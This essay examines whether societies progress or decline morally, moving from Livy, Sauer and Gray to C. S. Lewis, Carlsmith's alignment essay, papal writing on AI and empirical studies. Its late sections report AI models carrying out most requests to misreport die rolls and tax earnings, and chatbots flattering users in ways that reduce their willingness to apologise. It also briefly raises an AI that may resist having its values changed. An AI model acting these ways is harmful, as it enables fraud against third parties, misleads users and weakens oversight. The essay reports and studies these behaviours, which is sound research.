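Opinion polls also cannot show whether a whole society has made a moral mistake. A pollster in Virginia in 1850 might have found that white people considered their neighbours honest, friendly and quick to help, but this would not have shown whether slavery was wrong. John Paul II could have accepted every figure in Mastroianni and Gilbert's article and still believed that abortion is a grave evil. These data don't test MacIntyre's thesis either, since it concerns moral concepts and not conduct.

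### Which claims can fail

Researchers can test a claim about conduct if it names the conduct, the people and the period. The evidence suggests that American students are no less willing to cooperate with strangers than they were in the 1950s, and strongly suggests that the English are no more violent than their medieval ancestors. Americans do trust each other less than they did in 1972. Surveys provide no evidence that ordinary Americans have become less helpful since about 2000, and there is too little evidence to say much about everyday helpfulness in the decades before that.

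Patrick Deneen's worry that each generation will have less self-control than the last can also be tested, because psychologists have offered small children the same choice for half a century. A child can have one treat now, such as a marshmallow, or two after waiting several minutes alone with it. Stephanie Carlson and colleagues reported in 2018 that American children tested in the 2000s waited about two minutes longer on average than those tested in the 1960s. Nearly three-quarters of the adults they surveyed had expected today's children to give in sooner. The result is the opposite of what Deneen's theory would suggest, though it may not hold for everyone because the children came mostly from educated families.

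Some traditional virtues can also be tested by a standard that both sides accept. Most Americans disapproved of adultery in 1940 and most still do. In surveys since 1991, about one in six Americans who have ever been married has admitted to it, with no clear trend. So adultery doesn't seem to have become more common over that period, even though sex before marriage had become normal. Earlier surveys are too poor to show whether spouses in 1940 were more faithful.

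Better measurement won't settle the matter where the two sides don't share a standard. Mastroianni and Gilbert treat the Roman historian Livy, who complained some 2,000 years ago that his fellow citizens' morals had collapsed, as an early example of the illusion. Alexander points out that old Roman custom allowed a husband to kill his wife if he caught her drinking wine, since drink might lead her to adultery. Roman husbands no longer did this by Livy's time, so he may have been right that the Romans had abandoned their ancestors' strictness.

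## The standard by which a change counts as loss

If strictness in marriage is a virtue, Livy was right that the Romans had declined. If the old strictness was cruelty, they had improved.

Schwitzgebel's dials in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, each running from −1 to +1, can represent decline as easily as progress. Suppose the correct setting for some value is +0.8. A declining society might start at +0.7, slip to +0.2 over a few generations, recover a little and then settle near −0.5. An observer who didn't know the correct setting would see a trend followed by stability, just as in an improving society.

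### One record, two verdicts

Two observers might agree that over a century a society has come to prize equality much more, sexual restraint much less and loyalty to kin somewhat less. They might also agree that all three are good, but disagree about how much each one matters. Each observer would then reach a verdict by multiplying every change by the weight they give that value and adding up the results.

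| Value | Before | After | Change | Egalitarian's weight | Her score | Traditionalist's weight | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 0.8 | +0.56 | 0.2 | +0.14 |
| Sexual restraint | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.07 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Loyalty to kin | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | | | +0.45 | | −0.33 |

She sees progress and he sees decline, though neither is wrong about the facts. He counts the rise in equality as a gain, but too small to outweigh the losses. Someone who splits the remaining weight evenly between restraint and loyalty will see progress if she gives equality more than 0.44 of the total, and decline if she gives it less.

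Real disputes are often harder, because people also disagree about which direction is better. Anyone who agrees with Buchanan and Powell that many old sexual prohibitions restricted people for no good reason will count the fall in restraint as a gain.

The reasoning becomes circular when observers take their standard from one of the two periods they are comparing. Suppose a society's settings have moved over the past century by 0.7 on equality, 0.7 on restraint and 0.4 on loyalty, or 1.8 in all. An observer who assumes that today's settings are correct will call this progress, while one who assumes that the old settings were correct will call it decline. Either could have reached that conclusion without looking at the record. The first observer is less likely to notice the problem, because most people around her share her settings.

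### What a steady trend can show

Over several centuries, people in nearly every country have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and racial segregation, and towards democracy and votes for women. The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues that such a consistent trend can't be random, and that the best explanation is that people are slowly learning moral truths.

Robin Hanson replied in *Testing Moral Progress* that a steady trend is evidence against learning. A rational person who can foresee that tomorrow's evidence will raise her estimate should raise it today. Her estimates should therefore change unpredictably, much as share prices do.

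That is true for the learner, but not for someone who already knows the answer. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten, and a rational gambler starts by guessing five in ten. As he watches, his estimate will tend to climb towards eight, and a friend who knows the coin's bias will see a trend. So one long climb is compatible with learning, but Huemer describes many climbs in the same direction. Rational people who had watched their grandparents and then their parents become more liberal should have guessed where opinion was going and moved there at once. Either people learn far less efficiently than that, which is quite plausible, or something other than learning was changing their views.

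Hanson thinks wealth caused the change in modern values. One of the two main ways in which values differ between countries closely follows average national income. Countries move along this dimension as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth goes with an unusual jump in the values associated with it. Yet within a country, the people who hold these values most strongly are no richer than their neighbours. If wealth changes values regardless of whether the new ones are better, the change is drift. But wealth may also help people judge well. Hanson suggests that it reduces fear, and fear may make people worse judges of how to treat strangers.

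An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested another cause. Large groups that cooperate tend to defeat smaller ones, so people's loyalties may have widened from clans to tribes, nations and universal religions, making each older loyalty look narrow-minded. In the imaginary society, this process could lead people to value equality more and loyalty to kin less, whether or not either change was right.

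Opinion can also move steadily in a direction that almost everyone now regards as wrong. In the 1780s leading Virginians commonly called slavery an evil, though they went on owning slaves. Over the next two generations white Southerners defended it more and more confidently, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". By the standards of most people today, and of the slaves at the time, this was moral decline.

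### Corruption that hides itself

Thomas Jefferson, who owned more than 600 people over his lifetime, explained in the 1780s how slavery corrupts slaveholders. Their children watch them rage at slaves, he wrote, and imitate them by bullying the slave children. He thought only a prodigy could grow up that way with his morals intact. On this account, these children would become less able to see what was wrong with slavery, so they would struggle to detect the decline.

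The general idea that damage can hide itself is not suspicious. A pilot who is short of oxygen often feels fine, because the shortage impairs his judgement early on. But an instrument can measure his oxygen, his co-pilot may notice his mistakes, and once he recovers he will usually agree that something was wrong. Jefferson's claim allows similar checks. He described how the damage happens, so one could compare children raised in slaveholding families with children raised elsewhere. There were also people whom this upbringing had not blinded, including foreign visitors, Quakers and above all the slaves.

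A warning about corruption becomes a way to dismiss criticism when its author treats everyone who disagrees as corrupted. Danforth, John Paul II and Qutb all came close to this at times. They risked breaking a rule of probability, which is that if one answer to a question would make a claim more likely, the opposite answer must make it less likely. If nine in ten members of a congregation would deny having grown cold in their faith whether or not they had, neither a denial nor a confession is evidence of whether they had.

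Believers in progress can protect themselves in the same way, by blaming every objection on prejudice or privilege. Each side can then explain why the other can't see the truth, and an outsider has no reason to prefer either explanation.

Progress can also go unnoticed if standards rise faster than behaviour improves, because people then see more to condemn even as things get better. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), compares this to buying a higher-resolution camera, which shows more flaws in a face without making it uglier. He cites experiments in which David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out threatening faces over 1,000 trials. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to count more of the doubtful ones as threatening. But they judged the clearest cases much as before, which suggests that comparisons between periods are most reliable when they concern extreme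 acts, such as killing.

### Sauer's case against decline

Sauer thinks that social change is biased towards moral improvement, so he has to show that the case for decline is no stronger than the case for progress. He argues that much of the case for decline is weak. Writers who complain of stagnation often show only that growth has slowed, and some who denounce materialism seem mainly disappointed that technologies such as flying cars never arrived.

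Sauer also makes fun of Patrick Deneen's recommendation that families provide for themselves with the work of their own and their children's hands, replying, "your children's hands first." He does the same with Charles Murray's claim that America's rich and poor had more in common in the early 1960s. Murray's example is Marjorie Merriweather Post, a cereal heiress who had a footman behind every chair at dinner but served her guests ordinary beef, potatoes and broccoli. Sauer doubts that this equality much impressed the footmen.

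These are fair replies to the writers he discusses, but some of his other claims are less well supported. He says there is no mental health crisis and that doctors have simply become better at recognising depression. The research he cites appeared between 2008 and 2016. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the suicide rate rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, and better diagnosis can't explain the extra deaths.

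Sauer also says that not even the most ardent declinists deny the great progress in moral attitudes, but Qutb did deny it, and so would many conservative Catholics when it comes to abortion. MacIntyre doesn't appear in Sauer's bibliography. Sauer answers recent complaints about inequality, culture and community, but leaves the older philosophical and religious arguments largely unanswered.

Like Mastroianni and Gilbert, Sauer thinks pessimism has psychological causes, such as people's vivid memories of youth and the attention they pay to sudden disasters. He adds status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever exists now. But that bias should make people prefer present norms to their grandparents' norms, so it is a reason to distrust believers in progress too.

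He attributes progress to people copying arrangements that work and moving to places that treat them better. One example is Magdeburg, a German trading town whose laws more than eighty other cities copied in the Middle Ages. Under these laws a man no longer had to answer for a murder his son had committed. This was fairer to fathers, and it probably deterred murderers better because they couldn't pass the punishment on to their relatives.

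But bad arrangements spread as well. By Sauer's own account, the first states made life worse for almost everyone except their rulers, and often exterminated people who refused to join. He thinks that some societies have only recently regained the well-being that hunter-gatherers enjoyed before farming. For several thousand years, then, the supposed bias towards improvement did most people little good. He suggests that moral change may come in bursts, with long flat periods between them and possibly some decline. If so, it is hard to say what course of history would prove him wrong, and his theory has the same fault as a decline narrative that sets no time limit for the harm to appear.

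Sauer answers the charge of circularity by comparing moral change to a society of chess players in which some people ask for a few rules from poker. The new rules suit more people than the old ones did, so they ask for more, and neighbouring societies start to copy them. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the players to look down on chess if they had woken up one morning as poker players, but here the later standard grows out of the earlier one through experience. He adds that nobody objects when scientists judge past science by present standards.

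This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the past and the present have no standards in common. But the players who approve each new rule are already used to the previous one, so a series of small, popular changes could produce a game that the first players would have hated. Corruption could seem just like this to the people going through it. White Southerners moved from regretting slavery to praising it, and most of them presumably approved of each step. To rule out corruption, Sauer would have to show that people had good reasons for each change, not just that they approved of it.

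### Theories that flatter their authors

The British philosopher John Gray thinks theories of moral progress mostly endorse the opinions of the people who write them. In a 2019 review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress* in *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote that theories linking evolution with progress always defend the values of the author's own time and place. In Victorian Britain, Herbert Spencer used evolution to support unrestrained capitalism. Beatrice Webb, whom Spencer had mentored, later decided that social evolution had reached a higher stage in Stalin's Soviet Union. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel ranked the races and put "Caucasians" at the top.

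Gray argued that Buchanan and Powell had done something similar by making inclusion, or extending moral concern beyond one's own group, central. American academic liberals prize inclusion, he wrote, but a worker who has lost his livelihood to globalisation may care more about economic security, and people in poor countries about ending poverty. Gray (2014), in *Humanity is a figment of the imagination*, had already criticised the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky for turning the history of European morals into a story about the advance of reason.

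Gray's examples are good evidence that evolution is a poor guide to what is right. Spencer, Webb and Haeckel drew incompatible conclusions from it. Gray quotes the biologist T. H. Huxley, who explained this in 1893 by pointing out that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does.

The examples are much weaker evidence against the values themselves. Everyone learns their values somewhere, and a woman who learned in Ohio that slavery is wrong isn't mistaken because she learned it there. Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, in their *Review of The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2019), describe the book's main argument as a rebuttal of the idea that evolved psychology severely limits moral progress. Buchanan and Powell don't mainly try to derive inclusion from evolution, and their rebuttal could succeed even if inclusion mattered less than they think.

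Gray finds a real gap in Buchanan and Powell's argument. They assume that all people have equal basic status and say that anyone who disagrees should have to justify inequality, which, as Gray points out, only repeats the assumption. Their admirers can also assume too much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, reviewing Buchanan and Powell, wrote that vast progress over recent centuries "seems undeniable". He also wrote that we should have realised much of this since about the middle of childhood, but beliefs that seem obvious from childhood especially need checking.

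But Gray also relies on a standard he doesn't defend. In The New York Review of Books he described the return of torture and anti-Semitism as "moral regressions", and they can be regressions only if they fall short of some standard. His objection also applies to believers in decline such as Danforth and Qutb, who took their standards from the founders of their own communities.

Some theorists criticise their own society. Sauer believes in progress, but he also thinks that modern farming inflicts "unspeakable horrors" on animals, and most people around him eat meat. Because his standard condemns such a common practice, it can't simply come from approving of the present, though it may still come from the opinions of a smaller circle.

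### How people came to change their minds

People who can't agree on a standard may still agree about whether a change came about reasonably. People's acceptance of a new value is much stronger evidence in its favour if they were responding to arguments and experience than if they gave in to threats, payments or manipulation.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that much of political and moral history would fail this test. As the New Republic's *No Easy Answers* explains, he held that historians can present science as a series of arguments that one side won, but that the defenders of Europe's old aristocratic order died out without being refuted. Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, develops Williams's ideas by distinguishing histories of discovery, in which people find out a fact; of progress, in which they improve on their predecessors in ways those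 predecessors could have recognised; and of mere change, in which they just come to think differently.

One way to judge a change in values is to ask whether people would have adopted the new value even if it had been a bad one. Jim Rutt stopped despising homosexuals after working with gay colleagues. If they had been as bad as he expected, he would probably have kept his old opinion, so his experience was evidence about whether that opinion was right. In 1929 the publicist Edward Bernays, working for the American Tobacco Company, arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and called their cigarettes "torches of freedom". The taboo he attacked applied only to women, so an egalitarian may be glad that it went. But cigarettes are deadly, and the company would have paid Bernays to attack the taboo whether or not they were.

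How people came to hold a value is evidence about whether to trust it, but it doesn't settle whether the value is right. A bad process can have a good result. Union armies ended American slavery while many slaveholders still believed in it, and that doesn't make abolition a loss. Respectable methods can also lead people to terrible conclusions. In the early twentieth century, scientists and reformers used books and lectures to persuade many educated Americans that the state should sterilise people it considered unfit, and more than thirty states passed laws allowing it.

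Buchanan and Powell give more weight to how a change comes about. They wouldn't call a fall in disease moral progress if it came from a natural change in the environment, and they hesitate even over the long decline in violence, because it may have come from new incentives rather than better morals. Sauer objects that institutions that reliably make people behave better are a perfect example of moral progress. The dispute is partly about a word, but whether incentives or morals improved behavior matters for predicting what people will do, since people who refrain from violence only because they fear the police may become violent again when the police go on strike.

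A fair account examines how the older value was maintained as well as how the newer one spread. Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661, about ten years before Danforth praised the unity of the first settlers, so some of the agreement he mourned had depended on force.

### What the losing side could grant

MacIntyre asked whether members of a failing tradition could recognise its failure by their own standards. A similar question applies to people who defended a single value that lost. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh, a Virginian, argued that slaves were happier and better cared for than factory workers in the North. He was appealing to the welfare of slaves, which abolitionists also cared about. Hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union armies during the Civil War, which was strong evidence that he was wrong. A slaveholder who sincerely cared about their welfare could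 have admitted he was mistaken.

Other slaveholders had no such reason to change their minds. Stephen Hale, whom Alabama sent to persuade Kentucky to secede in 1860, was horrified by the thought of white and black people living as equals. Emancipation was a loss by his standard, and no evidence that freed slaves were happier would have made it a gain. If progress required the consent of people like Hale, they could veto any reform that took away their rank.

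In less extreme disputes, each side can usually concede something to the other. A traditionalist can accept that easier divorce allowed some women to escape violent husbands, and a reformer can accept that some children lost a home they would rather have kept. They may still disagree about the law, but neither has to deny that the change brought both gains and losses.

People agree most easily about a change when it brings a gain and no significant loss. If equality had risen in the imaginary society while restraint and loyalty stayed at 0.8, everyone who gave equality any weight would have called it progress. The end of footbinding comes close to this, since even traditional Chinese families could want their daughters both to walk and to marry. The egalitarian and the traditionalist would also agree that there had been a loss if people lied more and nobody gained anything of value from it.

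When a change brings both gains and losses, reporting each one is more informative than giving only a total. Sauer, for example, reports that more people than before think animals have rights, but that farms treat animals worse, and on a much larger scale. A single score for "concern for animals" would hide that belief and conduct had moved in opposite directions.

A society may be unable to keep the gains and refuse the losses, even when each is scored separately. Magdeburg's laws treated people more fairly partly by weakening the legal ties between fathers and sons. An official who gives his nephew a job is loyal to his family but unfair to the other applicants, and a government that stops him accepts somewhat less loyalty in return for more equality. The people who write its rules must give some weight to each, even if they never put it into numbers.

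## Technology as a cause of moral loss, from C. S. Lewis to AI

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, feared that science would one day give someone the power to make later generations share their values. People who write a society's rules have to weigh one value against another, but they have never had that power. Lewis explained the danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), three wartime lectures.

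Lewis began with an English textbook for schools by two writers he calls Gaius and Titius. They discuss a tourist who called a waterfall sublime, and they tell pupils that he was really describing his own feelings. Lewis thought that pupils who absorbed this lesson would later apply it to courage and justice. The lesson is a simple form of emotivism, so the textbook shows how a philosophical theory could reach people who never read philosophy, which MacIntyre's history doesn't explain. But one textbook isn't much evidence of how many people the theory reached.

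Lewis worried about pupils' feelings even more than their beliefs, because he thought reason can't control appetite without emotions trained since childhood. He said he would rather play cards with a sceptic about ethics whose upbringing had taught him that "a gentleman does not cheat" than with a blameless moral philosopher who had grown up among card sharps.

### A morality common to all

Lewis used the Chinese word *Tao*, or "way", for the basic moral principles he thought every civilisation had recognised. He accepted that others might call them natural law. In an appendix he collected examples, such as an ancient Egyptian's claim "I have not slain men" and Confucius's advice never to do to others what you wouldn't want done to you. He didn't offer these as proof of the principles, because he thought nobody can prove a first principle.

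Lewis's examples make old moralities look more alike than they were. For instance, he took from the Laws of Manu the remark that a cruel slanderer has the character of a cat, but the same code prescribes cutting out the tongue of a low-caste man who insults his superiors. Lewis admitted that traditional moralities contain contradictions and some absurdities.

Lewis argued that nobody can replace traditional morality with something more rational. Suppose a reformer wants to keep the idea that people should sometimes die for others, but without appealing to honour or love. He may say that such deaths are useful to the community, but that gives no particular soldier a reason to be the one who dies. He may appeal to an instinct to preserve the species, but instincts conflict, and having an instinct doesn't mean one ought to obey it. Lewis concluded that the reformer is relying on a traditional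 duty to posterity. Traditional morality also includes a duty to parents, and Lewis thought a reformer who calls that duty a superstition has no right to keep the duty to posterity.

A reformer needs some moral premise, but accepting one traditional duty doesn't commit him to the rest. Quakers rejected slavery because it conflicted with other things they believed, and Lewis allowed for reforms of this kind. He compared the good reformer to a poet who changes his native language out of love for it, and the bad one to a theorist who would change its spelling for the convenience of business. This suggests that a change is a development if it follows from principles that defenders of the old rule already consider more important than the rule itself, and a loss if it depends on abandoning those principles. This standard is hard to apply to divorce, because the reformer appeals to mercy and the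 traditionalist to keeping promises, and both principles are old.

### The conditioners

In his last lecture, Lewis turned to technology and pointed out that what people call "man's power over nature" is always held by some people and not others. Whoever owns the aeroplanes can refuse to carry other people, and can also bomb them. The living have a similar power over later generations, because they can use contraception and selective breeding to decide who will exist and what those people will be like.

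Lewis then imagined an age with perfect methods of breeding, education and propaganda. The people of that age could give their descendants any character they liked. Later generations might own better machines but would be weaker, because their ancestors had already decided how they would use those machines. Even in that age, a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would make the decisions for billions.

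Lewis saw two differences between the conditioners and the parents and teachers who have always tried to shape children. Parents and teachers mostly failed, and he thought this was lucky for the children, because some of the plans for them were bad. The philosopher John Locke, for example, had wanted them to wear leaky shoes. Parents and teachers also answered to the same morality they taught. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet to die for his country believed it himself. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

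The conditioners also have to decide which morality to give people. Lewis argued that they can't be guided by morality in deciding, because they regard it as one more product of their own techniques. They can act only on their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity's conquest of nature would then end with nature controlling humanity through the impulses of a few conditioners.

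Lewis expected readers to object that people had warned against every advance in science and had always been wrong. He replied with a joke about a man who finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that a second one would eliminate it. He thought that in some series the last step is unlike all the others. Explaining away one traditional belief after another may do little harm until people explain away the standard they used to judge the results.

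Lewis suspected that this final stage was not far off, but more than eighty years later nobody has come close to such power over human character. The Soviet government controlled the schools and the press for seventy years and used them to teach atheism. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox Christians then rose from 31 percent in 1991 to 72 percent in 2008, though few of them went to church. Human beings may become easier to condition, and people can shape artificial minds far more directly than human ones.

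### Must shaping successors be tyranny?

AI developers try to give their systems particular values, a task known as alignment. In his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed how closely some of them resemble Lewis's conditioners. They treat values as natural phenomena that engineers can understand and change, and many doubt that there are objective moral truths. Some, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also expect advanced AI to let one generation settle the values of all later ones. If Lewis was right, even the outcome they consider best would be a tyranny.

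Carlsmith first asks whether Lewis's argument assumes that there is an objective morality. If there is, people who have stopped believing in it may use their power over the future badly. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and wants to leave future people able to discover such a morality.

Lewis claims that without objective values all moral teaching is tyranny. Carlsmith thinks this is a threat instead of an argument, because it gives nobody a reason to think that such values exist. It would also make every parent a tyrant. A small child has no settled values yet for a parent to respect, so any parent who teaches generosity is helping to create the person who will later approve of it.

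Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confused creating someone with changing someone. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will instead create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. If you do, you have chosen Bob's values, but you haven't broken into Alice's house and altered her brain. Bob isn't a slave either, because he makes choices for his own reasons, and you don't force those choices by foreseeing them. If you learned that some powerful being had created you because it liked the goals you would have, you could still quit your job or join the circus.

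Carlsmith rejects Lewis's claim that the conditioners would have only impulses to guide them. They could refuse to make future people love cruelty because they themselves love kindness and don't want a cruel world. Lewis objected that people can't use a value to decide whether to keep that same value. But anyone who doubts a value, including a believer in the Tao, can examine it only with the help of other values they hold.

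Carlsmith still shares much of Lewis's worry. The comparison with Bob would excuse AI developers if they could create a finished mind in one step. In practice they adjust a system many times during training, and at some point it may have values and not want them changed. If such a system matters morally, continuing to adjust it is closer to altering Alice's brain. Carlsmith suggests judging any influence on existing minds partly by whether they consent, understand what is happening and can leave. He also distinguishes between methods, and is happy for others to try to change his values with arguments but not by editing his brain. He thinks it would be permissible to fire a dart that makes people kind at a Nazi who is about to murder children, but not at a harmless neighbour who likes stacking paperclips.

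Carlsmith also sees that people could create new minds tyrannically. A dictator might fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy would be glad to exist and would act for his own reasons, just like Bob, so neither fact can be enough to excuse the dictator. The wrong must have something to do with how he made the decision and whom he left out. Carlsmith wants any such decision to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate, and he wants people to become much wiser before they make an irreversible one.

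His example raises a difficulty for judging a change in values by its results. The copies would say that history had turned out well, but their approval is no evidence that it had, because the dictator designed them to say so.

### From Lake Como to the Vatican

Lewis's conditioners change people's values deliberately, but several Catholic writers think technology can damage values without anyone planning it. The Italian-born German priest Romano Guardini described this in *Letters from Lake Como* (1927). A sailor on the lake masters the wind with wood and cloth, but he still has to feel it and give way to it. Passengers on an ocean liner eat, dance and sleep as if they were in a city, and hardly need to notice the sea. Guardini thought something important had been lost, but he also told his readers to accept the new age and try to make it humane.

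Pope Francis drew on Guardini's later work in *Laudato Si'* (2015), an encyclical about the environment. He described a "technocratic paradigm", in which people treat everything as material to control and judge it by efficiency and profit. He admired aircraft and skyscrapers, and wrote that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age. He objected that people had come to think about everything else in a way that suits engineering. In January 2025 two Vatican departments extended the argument to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They warned that if people define intelligence as the ability to perform tasks, they may start to value one another by the tasks they can perform.

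Leo XIV gives the fullest version of the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He says that AI is not morally neutral, because its designers have to decide what a system will measure, ignore and maximise. He fears that a system that treats some lives as less worthy will look objective, which will make it hard for the people it harms to challenge it.

American hospitals have used a system of this kind to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But hospitals had spent less on black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of chosen patients who were black from about 18 to 47 percent. The case supports the pope's point that choosing what to measure is a moral decision. However, Obermeyer's team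 found the fault by checking the system's records, and a human official's prejudices are often harder to check.

Leo XIV also expects the technocratic paradigm to change how people see themselves. When they treat efficiency as the final measure of value, he writes, they are tempted to regard themselves as "a project to be optimized" and their weaknesses as defects. He thinks people learn compassion partly through illness, old age and failure. If they see every limit as a fault to remove, they may find it easier to decide that a disabled or dying person's life is worth less.

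This claim about moral concepts is hard to test. People treated themselves as projects long before computers. In the sixteenth century Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, told people to mark a dot on a chart each time they committed a particular fault and to compare one day's dots with the next. Counting steps on a watch is similar. Any loss must lie in what people now try to improve, and someone who counts steps so that he can keep playing with his grandchildren doesn't seem to have lost much.

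### Whose morality the machine has

Leo XIV doesn't think alignment would be enough, even if it worked. He argues that if a few companies decide which values their systems have, the companies' moral vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of those systems. He wants people to be able to debate these values openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice.

Leo XIV and Lewis fear much the same thing, but Lewis thought that only belief in an objective morality could prevent it. Leo shares that belief and adds political debate as a safeguard. The two can conflict, because an open debate may end in a decision that the pope considers wrong, such as letting AI systems help patients arrange euthanasia. A Catholic who disagrees with the majority could still prefer open debate to a company's private decision, since she can try to change the majority's mind.

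Leo XIV asks for caution, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace in adopting AI. He says this isn't opposition to progress, and he describes invention as a way of taking part in God's work of creation. He wants more time because he thinks laws and moral understanding develop more slowly than machines.

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth doubts that such measures can succeed. Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, published *Against the Machine* in 2025. By "the Machine" he means the system of technology, money and state power, which he thinks uproots people and replaces everything it can't control. In his account, older cultures rested on the past, a people, a place and prayer, and modern culture has replaced these with science, the self, sex and the screen. He suspects that AI is a spiritual force people are summoning as well as a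 thing they are building. He recommends giving up some technologies, or nearly all of them, much as monks give up possessions.

Nobody can check whether a spiritual force is at work in AI, just as nobody can check whether Hesiod's gods made a race of iron. Kingsnorth also leaves out child mortality when he compares the present with older cultures. In most of the ones he admires, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and parents would probably have accepted some uprooting to prevent those deaths.

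But he has a point about how hard it is for one person to refuse a technology. A man can throw away his phone, but his bank, his employer and his children's school may all assume he has one. The Amish manage better because they decide together. Many of their communities allow a shared telephone in a hut by the road but not in the house, where it might replace visits. They judge each device by how it affects their common life. This is close to what the popes recommend, but few other communities have enough agreement or authority to do it.

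### Judgement needs practice

Leo XIV writes that people learn to care for one another by doing it, for instance by reading to a child or keeping an old person company. In a 2015 article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor had already described what might happen if machines did more of this caring. She called it "moral deskilling", an idea she adapted from studies of factory work. When factories installed automatic machine tools, skilled machinists had fewer chances to use their judgement and younger workers never acquired it. Vallor thinks the same could happen to moral judgement.

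She starts from Aristotle's view that people learn to judge well by acting in many particular situations and seeing what happens. A daughter who looks after her elderly father learns when to insist that he take his medicine and when to leave him alone. If a robot looks after him, she may never learn this. She will then be less able to care for anyone else, and less able to tell whether the robot is caring for him well.

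Vallor doesn't say this has to happen. A robot that lifts the father out of bed could leave his daughter with more energy to talk to him, and a carer who is exhausted can learn resentment instead of patience. Whether a machine weakens people's judgement therefore depends on which part of the work it takes over and what they do with the time it saves.

There is some evidence that experts quickly lose technical skills this way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Moral skills are harder to test, because a doctor can check whether a growth was there,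 but there is no agreed test of whether a daughter has become a worse judge of her father's needs. Vallor's theory is plausible but largely untested.

### Cheating through a machine

Researchers have better evidence about honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

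In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting the rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves. Another told a machine exactly what to report for each number. A third group chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine, and the fourth turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
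|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine. About half used it, and they were about as honest as the people in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without quite telling anyone to lie. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates this effect. Only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as fully honest, so a person who chose at random would be counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

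People asked machines to cheat about as much as they asked other people to. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for a human and those for a machine. In a later experiment, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 83 percent of the earnings and people to declare 85 percent.

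Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them to comply. Across the die-roll and tax experiments, people obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for complete dishonesty. The AI models obeyed about 95 percent of them in the die-roll experiment and 60 percent in the tax experiment. A general reminder about fairness had a limited effect. Adding a direct ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions worked best, but this is impractical because someone would have to write a new ban for every kind of task.

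All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the figures may not describe current systems. The three newer models were harder to restrain than GPT-4.

If machines do obey more readily than people, conduct could get worse without any change in what people believe. A manager who wants false accounts has always needed a willing accountant, and some accountants refuse. If he can use a machine that never refuses, there will be more false accounts even if managers are no greedier than before. Engineers may be able to solve this problem by training machines to refuse. Most participants might welcome that, or at least not miss the machine, since 74 percent said after trying both ways of reporting that they would rather do the task themselves next time.

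### Chatbots that take your side

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of chatbot flattery in two experiments with about 1,600 people in all. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's response. In the other, they talked to a live chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that didn't automatically do so.

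People who got the flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the imagined conflicts and 10 percent in the real ones. This may be because the flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants still trusted the flattering chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again.

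That preference is the most worrying result because it gives companies a reason to make chatbots that flatter. It also resembles the kind of corruption that makes people less able to notice it. Someone who asks a flatterer whether she was in the wrong will probably hear that she wasn't, and may trust the flatterer more afterward.

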